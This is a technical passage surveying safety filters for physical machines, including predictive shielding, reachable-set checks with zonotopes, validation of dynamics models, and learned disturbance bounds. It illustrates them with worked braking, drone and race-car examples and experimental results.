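*Model predictive shielding* replaces the search with a simulation. The designer supplies one backup policy, such as full braking. The filter predicts the state after the proposed action and simulates the backup from there. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) describes this kind of check using a recoverable set, which is built from H-step simulations of the backup and a failure-free set in which the backup can keep the machine. If the next state is recoverable, the filter passes the proposed action. Otherwise it applies the backup.

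The shifting argument applies here too. Once the filter accepts a simulated backup, the rest of that simulation remains valid after the machine takes the first step.

A simulation needs no solver, takes a predictable amount of time and works with models that are hard to optimise over. But the filter accepts only states from which this one policy works. Suppose the car is approaching an obstacle at 20 m/s and would clear it by moving 2 m sideways. A shield with braking as its backup must intervene 25 m away. If the tyres can accelerate the car sideways at 8 m/s², the swerve takes 0.7 s, during which the car travels 14 m. A filter that also searches over steering can therefore intervene much closer to the obstacle, provided the road beside and beyond it is free.

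*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026), a review of shielding and two related methods, identifies a weakness they share and calls it "safety evaluation on backup". The filter decides whether to override the task controller based on what the backup would do next, not on what the task controller would do. For example, a task controller about to steer round the obstacle still loses control to a backup that can only brake.

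### When the solver fails or runs late

Recursive feasibility guarantees that a plan exists, but the solver still has to find it before the next action is due. According to Schoellig and colleagues, the search is a quadratic program if the dynamics and constraints are linear. Solvers handle these reliably. With nonlinear dynamics the problem is nonconvex, and a solver may stop without finding a valid plan even when one exists.

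Deadlines cause a similar problem. The average of 65.7 ms in the table above fits into a control step of 100 ms, but a run two standard deviations slower than average would take 106 ms. The test machine had only two state variables, although the code wasn't optimised for speed.

The filter already has a safe plan in memory, so if the search for a new one fails or takes too long, it can apply the next action of the old plan and try again at the following step. With an exact model, this is safe until the plan runs out, and then the terminal controller takes over. The old plan also gives the solver a good starting point.

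With an inexact model, replaying stored actions isn't enough, because nothing corrects the growing gap between the machine and the plan. The fallback then needs a tracking controller. The 2018 filter normally works without one, so a designer who wants it to survive solver failures has to construct one. Filters with an explicit K already have this controller.

The safety proof works for any plan that satisfies the constraints, even if it isn't the best one. The filter can therefore stop the solver early and accept a larger correction than necessary. It must first check that the plan satisfies the constraints, since many solvers go through invalid plans before reaching a valid one.

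### Recovering when no plan exists

A disturbance stronger than the designer allowed for can push the machine to a state from which no plan exists, leaving the filter with no output. A common remedy is to soften the limits on the machine's state, which means allowing plans to violate them. The filter first calculates the smallest violation that makes a plan possible, then looks for the action closest to the proposed one whose plan requires no greater violation. The limits on the actions stay hard because they are physical, such as the maximum braking force. If the original problem has a solution, the smallest violation is zero and the filter behaves as before.

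In their 2021 paper, Wabersich and Zeilinger show that simply softening the limits may not bring the machine back within them. Shifting a plan that contains a violation moves the violation one step closer, so the total violation may not decrease. They therefore tighten the limits slightly with each step of the plan, so that each shift reduces the remaining violation. They also give the terminal set a barrier function that a controller can always reduce from nearby states outside the set, which handles plans that end outside it.

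With these changes, the total violation acts as a barrier function for the whole filter. If the machine starts within a larger region around the safe set and no further disturbance occurs, the violation falls towards zero and the machine returns to the safe set. In the simulation of the car on the centre line, the car recovered in every run from the extreme points of this region. Because the smallest violations depend only on the present state, the filter can calculate them while the task controller is still choosing its action.

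Recovery makes sense for limits that a machine can cross and come back from, such as the edge of a lane or a maximum speed, but it can't undo a collision.

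## Forward reachable sets: checking every outcome the model allows

The predictive filters in the previous section plan a single path and leave room around it for errors. A filter can instead compute every state the machine might reach during a manoeuvre, and accept the manoeuvre only if all those states are safe. To do this within a control step, it needs a compact way to store sets of states and compute how they change over time.

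### The check

The filter checks a plan consisting of the proposed manoeuvre and a backup, such as braking to a stop. The forward reachable sets R₀, R₁, …, R_N follow the recursion from the second section, with the plan as the policy. The only difference is that R₀ contains every state the machine might currently be in, because sensors have errors.

The filter accepts the plan if

Rₖ ∩ F = ∅ for k = 0, …, N  and  R_N ⊆ Ω_f

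The first condition keeps every possible outcome out of the failure set F, and the second requires every outcome to end in the terminal safe set Ω_f. Wang and Althoff use this arrangement for a driving agent, with an intended trajectory, a fail-safe trajectory and an "invariably safe set".

As with the predictive filter, the rest of an accepted plan stays valid at the next step, so the machine can fall back on it. This check doesn't need tightened limits because the sets already include the model's error.

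If the designer already has a large safe set, the filter only needs to check one step ahead. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) requires only that all possible next states lie in a control-invariant set.

### A car with uncertain brakes

Suppose the car is driving at 20 m/s, its sensors give its position to within 0.5 m, and full braking slows it by somewhere between 7 and 9 m/s². The filter follows the extremes:

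| Time since braking began | Speed | Position |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 20 m/s | −0.5 to 0.5 m |
| 1 s | 11 to 13 m/s | 15.0 to 17.0 m |
| 2 s | 2 to 6 m/s | 21.5 to 26.5 m |
| Stopped | 0 m/s | 21.7 to 29.1 m |

The plan passes with a wall 30 m ahead but fails by 7 cm with a wall at 29 m. If the starting position and braking strength were each spread evenly over their ranges, only about one stop in 3,200 would reach the wall at 29 m, but a robust check still rejects the plan.

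If the task controller proposes coasting for 0.1 s before the backup begins, the range of possible stopping distances becomes 23.7 to 31.1 m. The wall is 30 m away, so the filter rejects coasting and brakes at once.

Reachability programs also compute a set for each time interval between these rows. From 1 s to 2 s, for example, the car stays between 15.0 and 26.5 m.

### Zonotopes

Intervals work well for a car on a straight line. With more variables, the intervals form a box, which can fit the reachable set badly. Suppose the dynamics rotate the state by 45° at every step, as an oscillation can. A square turned by 45° needs a box 1.41 times as wide. The next step rotates that whole box, including the corners the machine can't reach, so the box grows by the same factor again. After eight steps the true set is back where it began, but its box is 16 times as wide as at the start.

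Many filters use *zonotopes* instead. A zonotope has a centre c and a list of vectors g₁, …, g_p called generators:

Z = { c + α₁g₁ + … + α_p g_p : −1 ≤ αᵢ ≤ 1 }

Each generator stands for one source of uncertainty, and its factor αᵢ gives the size and direction of that uncertainty. In two dimensions, a zonotope is a polygon that looks the same after half a turn. A box is the special case with one generator along each axis.

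The car's state is (position, speed). After one second of braking, the centre is (16, 12). The generator (0.5, 0) represents the position error, and (0.5, 1) represents the brake uncertainty, since weak brakes leave the car up to 0.5 m farther along and 1 m/s faster. To advance another second, the filter adds each vector's speed to its position, subtracts (4, 8) from the centre for the braking, and adds a generator for the new second's brake uncertainty. The centre becomes (24, 4), and the generators become (0.5, 0), (1.5, 1) and (0.5, 1). The position is therefore 24 ± 2.5 m, as in the table. The zonotope also preserves the link between position and speed, which a box would lose: the car can be at 26.5 m only if it is still doing 6 m/s.

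The two operations are equally simple for any linear model. *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the rules for both. Applying a matrix to a zonotope means multiplying its centre and generators by that matrix, and adding two zonotopes means adding their centres and joining their lists of generators. Both results are exact. Zonotopes also need little storage, since one with 50 generators in ten dimensions takes only 510 numbers. The list of generators grows with every step, so programs occasionally replace many small generators with a few larger ones that cover them.

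The final test, whether R_N lies inside Ω_f, is harder. According to the same paper, deciding exactly whether one zonotope contains another is co-NP-complete, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. Filters instead check a simpler condition that guarantees containment when it is met, but is sometimes not met even when R_N lies inside Ω_f.

### Erring on the safe side

For most nonlinear machines, nobody can compute the exact reachable set, so programs compute an *enclosure*, a set guaranteed to contain it. They replace the dynamics with a simpler function, bound the resulting error and add that bound to the disturbance. If the enclosure doesn't overlap the failure set, neither does the true reachable set. If it does overlap, the filter rejects the plan, even though the plan may still be safe. A loose enclosure therefore leads to needless interventions but not to collisions,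 provided that D covers the real disturbances.

One reason the sets grow over the horizon is real uncertainty. As the car stops, the range of its possible positions grows from 1 m to more than 7 m. More accurate computation would not shrink that range, but feedback can. If a position drifts by up to 0.1 m per step, the range after 20 steps is ±2 m, but a controller that halves the deviation at each step keeps it within ±0.2 m.

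The other reason is the approximation itself. *Bridging the gap between safety and real-time performance in receding-horizon trajectory design* (Kousik, Vaskov and colleagues, 2018) describes how zonotope methods split time into short intervals and linearise the dynamics in each one. With coarser intervals or more strongly nonlinear dynamics, the sets quickly become conservative. Using shorter intervals or splitting the sets into pieces limits their growth but takes more computation.

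Set-based methods can handle more variables than Hamilton–Jacobi methods, but they are less general. The survey *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that they can't represent arbitrary non-convex sets and depend on particular families of shapes.

### Polynomial zonotopes

In a *polynomial zonotope*, some generators are multiplied by products or powers of the factors, such as α₁α₂ or α₁², so the shape can be curved or lopsided. More usefully, the representation can show which action leads to which outcome.

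Suppose a vehicle can choose a speed of 10 + 2α₁ m/s and a heading of 0.1α₂ radians to the left. After one second, it is about 10 + 2α₁ metres ahead and, multiplying speed by angle, α₂ + 0.2α₁α₂ metres to the left. Wind adds up to 0.1 m either way. If a wall runs 1 m to the left, the vehicle avoids it for every possible wind if

α₂ + 0.2α₁α₂ + 0.1 < 1

This condition depends only on the action. If the task controller proposes the highest speed and the sharpest left turn (α₁ = α₂ = 1), the left side is 1.3 and the filter has to change the action. At the same speed, it could allow a heading just under 0.075 radians. An ordinary zonotope can't represent the product α₁α₂, so a filter that uses one has to treat that term as a separate uncertainty of ±0.2 m. The heading limit then falls to 0.07 radians, even at low speed, where 0.1 radians would be safe.

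### Computing the sets in advance

Reachability-based trajectory design, the method of Kousik and colleagues, does the most demanding computation offline. Earlier methods either computed reachable sets in advance for a fixed list of manoeuvres, which might include nothing suitable for a new situation, or bounded the error for a planner that could choose any manoeuvre, which made the bound very large. Kousik and colleagues instead use a continuous family of manoeuvres with a few adjustable parameters. For their two-wheeled Segway robot, these are speed and turning rate.

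The method uses a simple model to generate manoeuvres and a detailed one to describe how the robot follows them. Before deployment, the designer bounds the gap between the two models and computes a single set containing every position the robot's body might occupy under any manoeuvre in the family. The set pairs each position with the manoeuvre parameters that lead to it.

At runtime, the robot uses this record to find, without running a simulation, the parameters that could bring it into contact with each obstacle. It rules those out, and an optimiser picks the best of the rest. Suppose the car's manoeuvres are to hold 20 m/s for τ seconds and then brake, where τ is the parameter. The car travels at most 20τ + 29.1 m, so a wall at 35 m rules out every τ above about 0.3 s.

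An obstacle's edge has infinitely many points, so Kousik and colleagues replace each obstacle with a finite set of points, chosen so that avoiding them also keeps the robot clear of the whole obstacle. The optimiser then has a finite list of constraints.

Every manoeuvre lasts long enough for the robot to stop, so if the optimiser finds no new plan within its time limit, the robot completes the old one and comes to rest. Kousik and colleagues tested the method on the Segway at up to 1.25 m/s, replanning every 0.5 s, and on a small car-like rover at 1.5 m/s, replanning every 0.375 s. Both robots detected randomly placed boxes with a laser scanner. The robots avoided collisions in thousands of simulations and dozens of hardware runs. The guarantee covers ground robots among stationary obstacles and depends on the bounds on tracking and position error.

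*Reachability-based Trajectory Safeguard (RTS)* (2020) turns this planner into a filter for reinforcement learning. The learning agent proposes the parameters, and the filter uses the reachable set to check them. If they are unsafe, the filter tries random alternatives to find a safe replacement. This search can fail even when a safe choice exists, especially if there are many parameters.

### Projecting onto the nearest safe action

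Kochdumper, Krasowski and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning via Action Projection using Reachability Analysis*, replace the random search with an optimisation and work with the machine's full nonlinear model. At each decision their filter

1. obtains a polynomial zonotope for all allowed actions at once, with the actions' factors kept separate from those for noise and approximation error;
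2. turns each overlap with an obstacle into a condition on the action, as in the wall example;
3. finds the action closest to the proposed one that meets every condition.

The third step is difficult because a vehicle can pass an obstacle on either side. To stay outside a polygon, the vehicle has to be beyond at least one of the polygon's edges, and the solver has to choose which. This makes the problem a mixed-integer program, whose solving time can grow exponentially with the number of choices. To save time, the filter can merge similar conditions or enclose the polynomial zonotopes in ordinary ones, though both make it more cautious. Designers can also compute the reachable sets in advance. For sets computed online, the amount of computation grows with the fifth power of the number of state variables, so doubling the variables multiplies it by about 32.

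Kochdumper and colleagues tested the filter on four systems:

| System | State variables | Look-ahead | Average solving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real F1tenth model racing car | 5 | 2 s | 140 ms |
| Simulated car in traffic | 4 | 0.8 s | 43 ms |
| Simulated quadrotor in a vertical plane | 6 | 0.5 s | 4 ms |
| Simulated quadrotor in a tunnel | 10 | 3 s | not given |

The planar quadrotor was fastest because its safe region was convex, which left no choice of sides.

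The model car reached its goal with the filter and crashed into an obstacle without it. This shows that the method can run on a small onboard computer, but the paper illustrates only one course.

The traffic test covered 2,000 scenarios and used predicted sets for the other road users. Without the filter, the agent collided in 10 scenarios and reached its goal in 1,907. With the filter, it never collided and reached its goal in 1,925, so the corrections did not interfere with the task. Merging similar conditions reduced the solving time to 35 ms, but the agent reached its goal in one fewer scenario.

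The planar quadrotor had to follow a path that ran partly through a forbidden region. An agent given no information about the region entered it, as did one penalized for violations during training. With the filter, the quadrotor stayed out of the region.

The tunnel test compared projection with the earlier safeguard, random search, using the same trained agent in 100 tunnels with random obstacles. Both filters intervened in 5,078 of 5,760 steps (88%), so they chose most of the actions. Projection reduced the average correction only slightly, from 1.22 m/s to 1.13 m/s.

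The basic version of this filter has no terminal safe set, so it guarantees safety only up to its horizon. The horizon in the traffic test was 0.8 s, and a car braking at 8 m/s² slows by only 6.4 m/s in that time. No collisions occurred in the test, but the guarantee does not rule them out beyond the horizon. Kochdumper and colleagues suggest adding a fail-safe planner or requiring every plan to end at a standstill, as the earlier safeguard does.

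### When the noise has no bound

An enclosure can only be computed for bounded disturbances, and some noise is unbounded. *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (Li and Bastani, 2019) estimates the reachable sets by sampling instead. The model predictive shielding from the previous section simulates the backup once, which isn't enough when noise makes every run different. The robust version simulates it many times with random noise and fits a box B(t) around the results at each step t. The machine may follow the task controller's action only if the backup's planned path stays far enough from the limits to leave room for these boxes and ends far enough inside an invariant set.

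A new run can always land outside these boxes, so they are not enclosures. For one variable at one moment, the chance that a new run falls outside the range of N earlier ones is 2/(N + 1), which is one in a thousand after 1,999 runs. Each additional combination of variable and time step can add as much again. Li and Bastani's guarantee therefore allows a small chance that an accepted backup fails, and another small chance that misleading samples made the first figure wrong. With unbounded noise, no controller is certain to keep the machine in the final set either, and for that part they rely on the controller's good performance in experiments.

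### Tighter bounds on a real drone

How much a set-based filter allows depends heavily on the assumed disturbances. Hadjiloizou, Welle and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with Reduced Conservativeness*, measured this on a Crazyflie drone learning to fly through a narrowing artificial canyon, where air from the rotors bounces off the walls. Their filter uses zonotopes and a linearised model with six state variables. It accepts an action if the forward reachable set avoids the walls and the drone could return to its present state from anywhere in that set. The present state replaces the terminal safe set, so the method works only if the drone starts in a safe state. A conventional controller takes over when an action fails the check.

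One version of the filter used fixed worst-case bounds on the disturbances. The other predicted the disturbances from recent flight data and set the bounds at the predicted mean plus or minus three standard deviations. In five flights with each version, the filter classified an average of 25% of the learning controller's actions in the canyon as safe with the fixed bounds and 63% with the learned bounds.

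The narrower sets let the controller gather more experience, but they no longer cover every disturbance in the original worst-case range. Hadjiloizou and colleagues expect the learned bounds to handle well-behaved disturbances such as wind gusts, but not a person suddenly pushing the drone.

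## The dynamics model and what happens when it is wrong

Once its filter assumed smaller disturbances, the drone in the canyon could use far more of its actions. Such a change can also void the filter's guarantee, which holds first for the dynamics model and extends to the real machine only if the model meets one condition.

### What a valid model is

Let x⁺ be the state the machine really reaches after taking action u in state x. The model is *valid* if

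x⁺ ∈ { f(x, u, d) : d ∈ D }

for every state and action that can occur during operation. The model doesn't have to be accurate. The real next state only has to lie somewhere in the predicted range.

This is enough because a robust safe set allows for every disturbance in D. One of those disturbances reproduces what the machine really does, so the real next state is also in the set.

A model can be accurate and still be invalid. Suppose full braking decelerates the car at 8 m/s². A model that assumes exactly 8.1 m/s² is off by only about 1%, but a filter that uses it brakes 0.3 m too late from 20 m/s, and the car hits the wall at about 2 m/s. A model that allows any value from 5 to 9 m/s² is valid because the range includes the real value, even though its midpoint is off by 1 m/s².

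*Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lützow, Urbano and colleagues, 2026) calls a model *reachset-conformant* if its forward reachable set contains the machine's at every step, for every allowed start and sequence of inputs. *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff, 2026) compares this with a stricter condition, *trace conformance*, which requires the model to be able to reproduce every complete sequence of the machine's outputs.

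Suppose a car's braking deceleration varies between 7 and 9 m/s² during a stop, while the model treats it as an unknown constant in that range. At each moment the model covers every position the car might have, so a filter can use it to check that a planned stop avoids a wall. But no constant reproduces a stop that begins at 7 m/s² and ends at 9. This mismatch doesn't affect the wall check, but it can cause problems if a filter uses past measurements to narrow the range.

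The disturbance bound doesn't have to hold everywhere. For any α ≥ 0, the states with V(x) ≥ α form a safe set, as with the pendulum's buffer of 0.02. A machine that moves continuously can leave such a set only through the set's boundary, where V(x) = α. Fisac and colleagues use this to show that if the bound holds at every state on one of these boundaries, and the filter applies the safest action there, the machine stays inside, however wrong the model is elsewhere.

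### The price of a wider range

On a level road, the car's maximum braking force is its weight times the friction coefficient μ. The car can therefore slow by at most 9.81μ m/s², so stopping from a speed of v m/s takes at least v²/(2 × 9.81μ) metres. A robust filter has to assume the lowest friction its model allows.

| Lowest friction in the model | Stopping distance from 20 m/s |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 22.7 m |
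| 0.6 | 34.0 m |
| 0.3 | 68.0 m |
| 0.1 | 204 m |
| 0 | never stops |

If the filter assumes a friction coefficient of 0.9 but the actual value is 0.6, the car begins its emergency stop 22.7 m from the wall and hits it at 11.5 m/s. If the filter assumes 0.6 when the actual value is 0.9, the car brakes 11.3 m earlier than necessary.

The model in the bottom row is valid on any road, but its safe set excludes every car moving towards a wall, however far away the wall is. It is a less extreme version of the model from the first section, in which the disturbance alone determines the next state.

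### Bounded and probabilistic uncertainty

The robust and probabilistic guarantees from the first section overlap in practice. Hess and colleagues give the example of a car in a crosswind. A robust guarantee covers every wind up to a specified maximum speed. The designer then has to either exclude stronger winds as outside the car's intended use or show that they are sufficiently rare. A worst-case guarantee can therefore also depend on the probability that conditions stay within the specification.

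Conversely, a filter can be robust against every error in a set that contains the true error only with probability p. The predictive filter that planned only where its model was good is an example. The meaning of p depends on the source of the uncertainty. Gusts differ between runs, so a bound that fails in 5% of runs can cause trouble only in those runs. A model error, such as a wrong mass, is the same in every run, so 95% confidence in a bound on it leaves a 5% chance that the bound is wrong every time, perhaps for every machine built to the same design.

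### Measuring the range

Engineers usually fit a model by minimising its average prediction error. As Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff point out, this makes the model accurate on average but puts no limit on individual errors. Suppose ten test stops give decelerations from 7.2 to 8.6 m/s², averaging 8. A filter that assumes 8 m/s² will brake too late whenever the brakes are weaker than average.

The alternative is to look for the smallest uncertainty that explains all the measurements:

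minimise the total size of the predicted sets, subject to every measured output lying in the predicted set for its time step

The constraint rules out a range that is too narrow for the data, and the objective keeps the range from growing so wide that the filter permits nothing. Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff start from a given model, which may come from physics, and keep its equations unchanged. They describe the uncertainty with zonotopes, so they can find the range with a linear program. In tests on two simulated systems and on data from an industrial robot, their models covered new behaviour more reliably than simpler methods, with sets of similar or smaller size.

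Older methods require the designer to choose the noise bounds before finding parameters that fit the data. According to *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024), choosing these bounds is usually difficult for real systems. If they are too wide, the model is needlessly conservative, and if they are too tight, there may be no parameters that fit.

Even a range that covers all past measurements can miss the next one. If the eleventh stop comes from the same distribution as the first ten, it has a 1 in 11 chance of being the weakest so far. After 999 stops, the chance is 1 in 1,000. Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff derive guarantees for unseen behaviour that, like this calculation, don't depend on the shape of the distribution. These guarantees require the new situations to be statistically similar to the tested ones, so a thousand stops on dry roads don't support a guarantee on ice.

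Complex machines pose a further problem because engineers keep changing their parts. Lützow, Urbano and colleagues prove that valid models of separate parts combine into a valid model of the whole, even when the parts form feedback loops. If a machine has four subsystems with three versions each, engineers need to analyse 12 versions instead of 81 combinations. When a part changes, they can immediately widen the range of behaviour its model allows, then narrow it once they have new measurements. The method worked on a test bench for car brakes, including a hydraulic unit whose inner workings the researchers treated as unknown.

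Contact is harder to model because a robot's behaviour changes abruptly when it touches something. *Efficiently Obtaining Reachset Conformance for the Formal Analysis of Robotic Contact Tasks* (Tang and Althoff, 2024) includes uncertainty in these transitions as well as in the motion between them. Tang and Althoff identified models for two real robots with three degrees of freedom each, and report that the approach substantially reduces the testing an industrial application needs.

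### Learning the error from data

A filter can also learn a correction to its model. Wabersich and colleagues split the true dynamics into three parts:

true dynamics = physical model + learned correction + remaining error

Only the error that remains after the correction needs a bound, and a good correction makes this error much smaller than the original. Some filters use a correction without bounding the remaining error. The designer then tightens the limits by hand until the machine behaves safely in tests, which is practical but gives no guarantee.

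The remaining error never shrinks to zero, partly because the data are imperfect. To learn an error in acceleration, for instance, the filter has to calculate acceleration from measured speeds, which amplifies the noise. Wabersich and colleagues compared several ways to do this on data from a Segway. Taking differences between successive measurements, or fitting a curve very closely to them, produced nearly twice the error of fitting smoother curves. But smoothing also removes real, rapid changes in the motion, so the model can't learn them.

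*Gaussian processes* are a common way to learn both the correction and its uncertainty. A Gaussian process takes measurements of an unknown function at scattered points and returns, for any point, a mean m(x) and a standard deviation σ(x). The standard deviation is small near the data and large far from them. For a single disturbance, the bound at each state is

D(x) = [ m(x) − zσ(x), m(x) + zσ(x) ]

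With z = 1.96, the bound contains the true disturbance with 95% probability. A Hamilton–Jacobi solver can use a different bound at each grid point, so the filter restricts the machine less where there is more data.

However, the 95% applies to each state separately. If the errors at 20 states were independent, the chance that all 20 bounds hold would be 36%. Errors at neighbouring states are usually similar, which raises that chance, but the probability for all states together is still unknown. Wabersich and colleagues note that a bound on the whole function usually requires extra knowledge, such as how quickly the error can change from one state to the next. The resulting bound can be too cautious to use.

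### When observations contradict the model

Because a learned bound may be wrong, Fisac and colleagues have the filter keep checking it during operation. They use new measurements to update the Gaussian process, then calculate λ(x), the probability that the true disturbance at the present state lies within the bound behind the current value function. The filter follows the rule

u = u_task if V(x) > 0 and λ(x) > λ₀, otherwise u = π*(x)

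The first condition is the usual switching rule. The second makes the filter take over when the model looks unreliable, even if the machine is far from the boundary of the safe set.

Suppose the process predicted a disturbance of 0 with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s², which gives a bound of ±0.98. If new measurements move the mean to 0.8 and the standard deviation stays the same, λ falls from 95% to 64%. With a threshold λ₀ of 80%, the filter would intervene. A threshold closer to 95% would make the filter react to minor deviations, while a lower one would raise the chance that the disturbance exceeds the bound before the filter acts.

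The filter then applies the safest action instead of the safe action closest to the proposed one. Fisac and colleagues prefer the safest action because it is predicted to increase the safety margin most, which is useful when the prediction is in doubt.

This check covers only the current state. A stronger version calculates the probability that the bound holds everywhere on at least one of the boundaries V(x) = α that still surround the machine. That gives a guarantee for all time, but the available numerical methods could handle only about 25 sample points at once, so the experiments used the local check.

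In one of these experiments, a quadrotor had to alternate between hovering at 1.5 m and at 0.1 m above the floor. The filter began with a bound of ±1.5 m/s² on the unmodelled acceleration. After 10 seconds of flight, it learned a new bound and computed a new safe set, which took about 2 seconds. This set was too large because the bound was based on too little data. The quadrotor soon measured disturbances near the edge of the new bound, and the filter's confidence check repeatedly stopped it from descending, which prevented a crash. A third bound, based on 20 seconds of data, produced a safe set between the first two in size, after which low confidence triggered no further interventions.

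In another experiment, Fisac and colleagues switched on a fan near the floor after about 45 seconds. The filter's bound of ±2 m/s² didn't cover the effect of the airflow. The quadrotor hit the ground repeatedly without the check, but with it, the filter detected the discrepancy and kept the quadrotor out of the affected region for the rest of the flight. The fan pointed slightly upwards, so its effect grew as the quadrotor descended, which gave the filter some time to react. A disturbance that appeared at full strength would leave less time.

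The check matters more for complex machines, whose safe sets take longer to recompute. Wabersich and colleagues describe a later simulation with a ten-variable quadrotor model, in which each update averaged nearly three and a half minutes. According to Hess and colleagues, industrial standards similarly require an automated system to detect when it is leaving its specified operating conditions and to begin a controlled fallback.

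### Ruling out parameters

If the unknown part of the model is a fixed number, such as a mass or a spring constant, a filter can narrow its range without probabilities. Didier, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Adaptive Model Predictive Safety Certification for Learning-based Control*, start from a set of possible parameters Θ₀ and remove those that the measurements rule out:

Θₖ = Θₖ₋₁ ∩ { θ : xₖ − f_θ(xₖ₋₁, uₖ₋₁) ∈ W }

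Here f_θ is the model with parameter θ, and W contains the remaining disturbances. A parameter θ remains a candidate if some disturbance in W would explain the difference between the prediction of f_θ and the measured state.

Suppose full braking slows the car at between 5 and 9 m/s², and disturbances change its speed by at most 0.05 m/s per 0.1 s step. If one step of full braking reduces the speed by 0.76 m/s, the braking deceleration must be between 7.1 and 8.1 m/s². If the next step reduces it by 0.70 m/s, the deceleration must also be between 6.5 and 7.5 m/s², so only 7.1 to 7.5 m/s² is consistent with both steps. Assuming the weakest braking in the range and the worst disturbances, the filter can lower its estimate of the distance needed to stop from 20 m/s from about 44 m to 30 m.

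If the true parameter is in the initial parameter set, no measurement can remove it. As measurements come in, the parameter set can only shrink, and the filter's safe set can only grow. The Gaussian process in the quadrotor experiment lacked this property, so its second safe set could be too large.

Didier and colleagues tested the method on simulated chains of masses joined by springs of unknown stiffness. A predictive filter planned for every stiffness still considered possible. After 30 seconds, its safe set had grown by 21% for three masses and by 100% for eight. Adding states from earlier successful plans to the terminal safe set raised these figures to 28% and 120%. Even before learning anything, the three-mass filter had a safe set about 60% larger than that of an older filter, which treated the unknown but constant stiffness as an extra disturbance that could change at every step.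 The eight-mass version took 340 ms per step on average, longer than its 200 ms control step, so it would need a faster solver to run on a real machine.

The method assumes that the parameter stays constant. Suppose the car with a surviving range of 7.1 to 7.5 m/s² drives onto a wet road where it can brake at only 5 m/s². The next measurement gives a range of 4.5 to 5.5, which doesn't overlap with the surviving range, so the filter can detect that an assumption has failed. A smaller change is more dangerous because it can go undetected. If braking drops to 6.7 m/s², a measurement might give a range of 6.2 to 7.2, leaving a surviving range of 7.1 to 7.2. This range is narrower than before but excludes the true value, so the filter overestimates how hard the car can brake.

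### One value function for many levels of grip

Another approach is to prepare safe sets for many conditions and tell the filter which condition applies. *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering* (Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues, October 2026) measures what happens when the filter is told the wrong one. It uses one neural network, trained to represent a car's value function for friction coefficients from 0.4 to 2.0. The network's inputs include the assumed friction, the shape of the track ahead and the size of the disturbances, so changing the assumed friction gives a different safe set without retraining. The next section explains how such networks learn.

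The car model has eight state variables:

- its distance along the track, its distance from the centre line and its heading relative to the track
- its speed, its rate of turn and its sideslip, the angle between where the car points and where it moves
- its steering angle and its driving or braking force

The controller sets how fast the steering angle and the force change, so the model accounts for the time they take to respond. The disturbances push the car sideways and make it turn. The safety margin is the distance from the car's centre of gravity to the nearest edge of the track. The value function covers the next 12 seconds in steps of 0.05 seconds.

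At each control step, the filter tests 129 possible actions, including the proposed one. Among those that satisfy a barrier condition, it applies the one closest to the proposed action. If none does, it uses a recovery policy learned together with the value function.

Sahin and colleagues first tested the filter in simulation with a task controller that they had deliberately tuned to demand too much of the tyres. Without the filter, the car left the track in every run. They then varied the true friction and the assumed friction separately between 0.52 and 1.32, with 30 runs for each of 81 combinations. When the two values matched, the car never left the track. Errors of up to about 0.10 were also harmless, but larger ones were not:

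| True friction | Assumed friction | Runs that left the track |
|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | 0.92 | 0% |
| 0.92 | 0.72 | 40% |
| 0.92 | 1.12 | 43% |
| 0.92 | 0.30 too low or too high | about 90% |
| 0.72 | 0.52 | 17% |
| 0.72 | 0.92 | 73% |

The difference between friction of 0.9 and 0.6 in the stopping-distance example is as large as the errors that sent the car off the track in about 90% of runs. The evidence that some errors are harmless is weaker than the evidence that others cause failures, because 30 runs without a failure are still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 10%.

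A value function trained only for a friction of 0.92 failed in every run at 0.4 and 0.6, and in a third to over half of the runs at 1.2 and above. The adjustable value function, which takes friction as an input, had no failures from 0.4 to 2.0 when that input was correct, even on 11 tracks that were not in its training data. On the tracks it was trained on, it was at most 2% slower than value functions trained separately for each level of friction. However, it needs a good friction estimate, which has to come from outside the filter.

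### Why pessimism also failed

If the friction estimate is too high, the filter assumes more grip than the car has and intervenes too late. The intervention rate fell from 92% with the most pessimistic friction assumption to 60% with the most optimistic one.

Underestimating grip would only make a car heading for a wall brake early. On the track, it made the filter intervene more often, and the car still left the track. Sahin and colleagues explain that the filter gives cautious commands because it assumes little grip, and that these commands can themselves cause a failure when the car has more grip than assumed. They don't trace individual failures, but steering is a plausible cause. The same steering angle turns a car more sharply on a road with good grip than on a slippery one. A track has an edge on each side, so turning too sharply can be as dangerous as not turning enough.

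The definition of a valid model gives a more general reason. In this filter, a friction of 0.72 means exactly 0.72, not "0.72 or more", so the real next state can lie outside the predicted range if the true value is 0.92, just as it can if the true value is 0.52. The allowed disturbances probably explain why small errors did no harm, but they can't cover large ones. To be cautious, the filter would need an action that works for every friction value in a range.

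As a simple step in this direction, Sahin and colleagues tried a version of their filter that used the lowest value over all friction levels within 10% of the assumed one. It had no failures, but the assumed friction was correct in every reported test, so the tests don't show how much friction error this version can tolerate. Using the lowest value also doesn't guarantee that one action is safe across that range, because each friction level may require a different action, as with the wall and the truck in an earlier section.

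On a slippery surface, underestimating friction still caused fewer failures than overestimating it. At a true friction of 0.72, 73% of runs failed when the assumed value was 0.20 too high, compared with 17% when it was 0.20 too low.

### A driver told to leave the track

Sahin and colleagues then installed the filter in a full-size electric car on a closed, dry test surface with a measured friction of 0.92. They told a professional driver to try to leave a marked oval corridor extending 3.4 m either side of its centre line. The car reached 20.8 m/s and accelerations of about 0.99 g, close to the limit of its tyres. Its centre of gravity stayed within the corridor in every session.

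The filter changed the driver's commands 84% of the time. It intervened 99% of the time near the boundary of the safe set and 15% of the time where the value function was highest. Near the boundary, it often steered in the opposite direction to the driver.

They also gave the filter friction values of 0.80, 0.85 and 1.00, and the car stayed in the corridor each time. The effect on the intervention rate was unclear, because two consecutive drives with the same setting differed by 23 percentage points.

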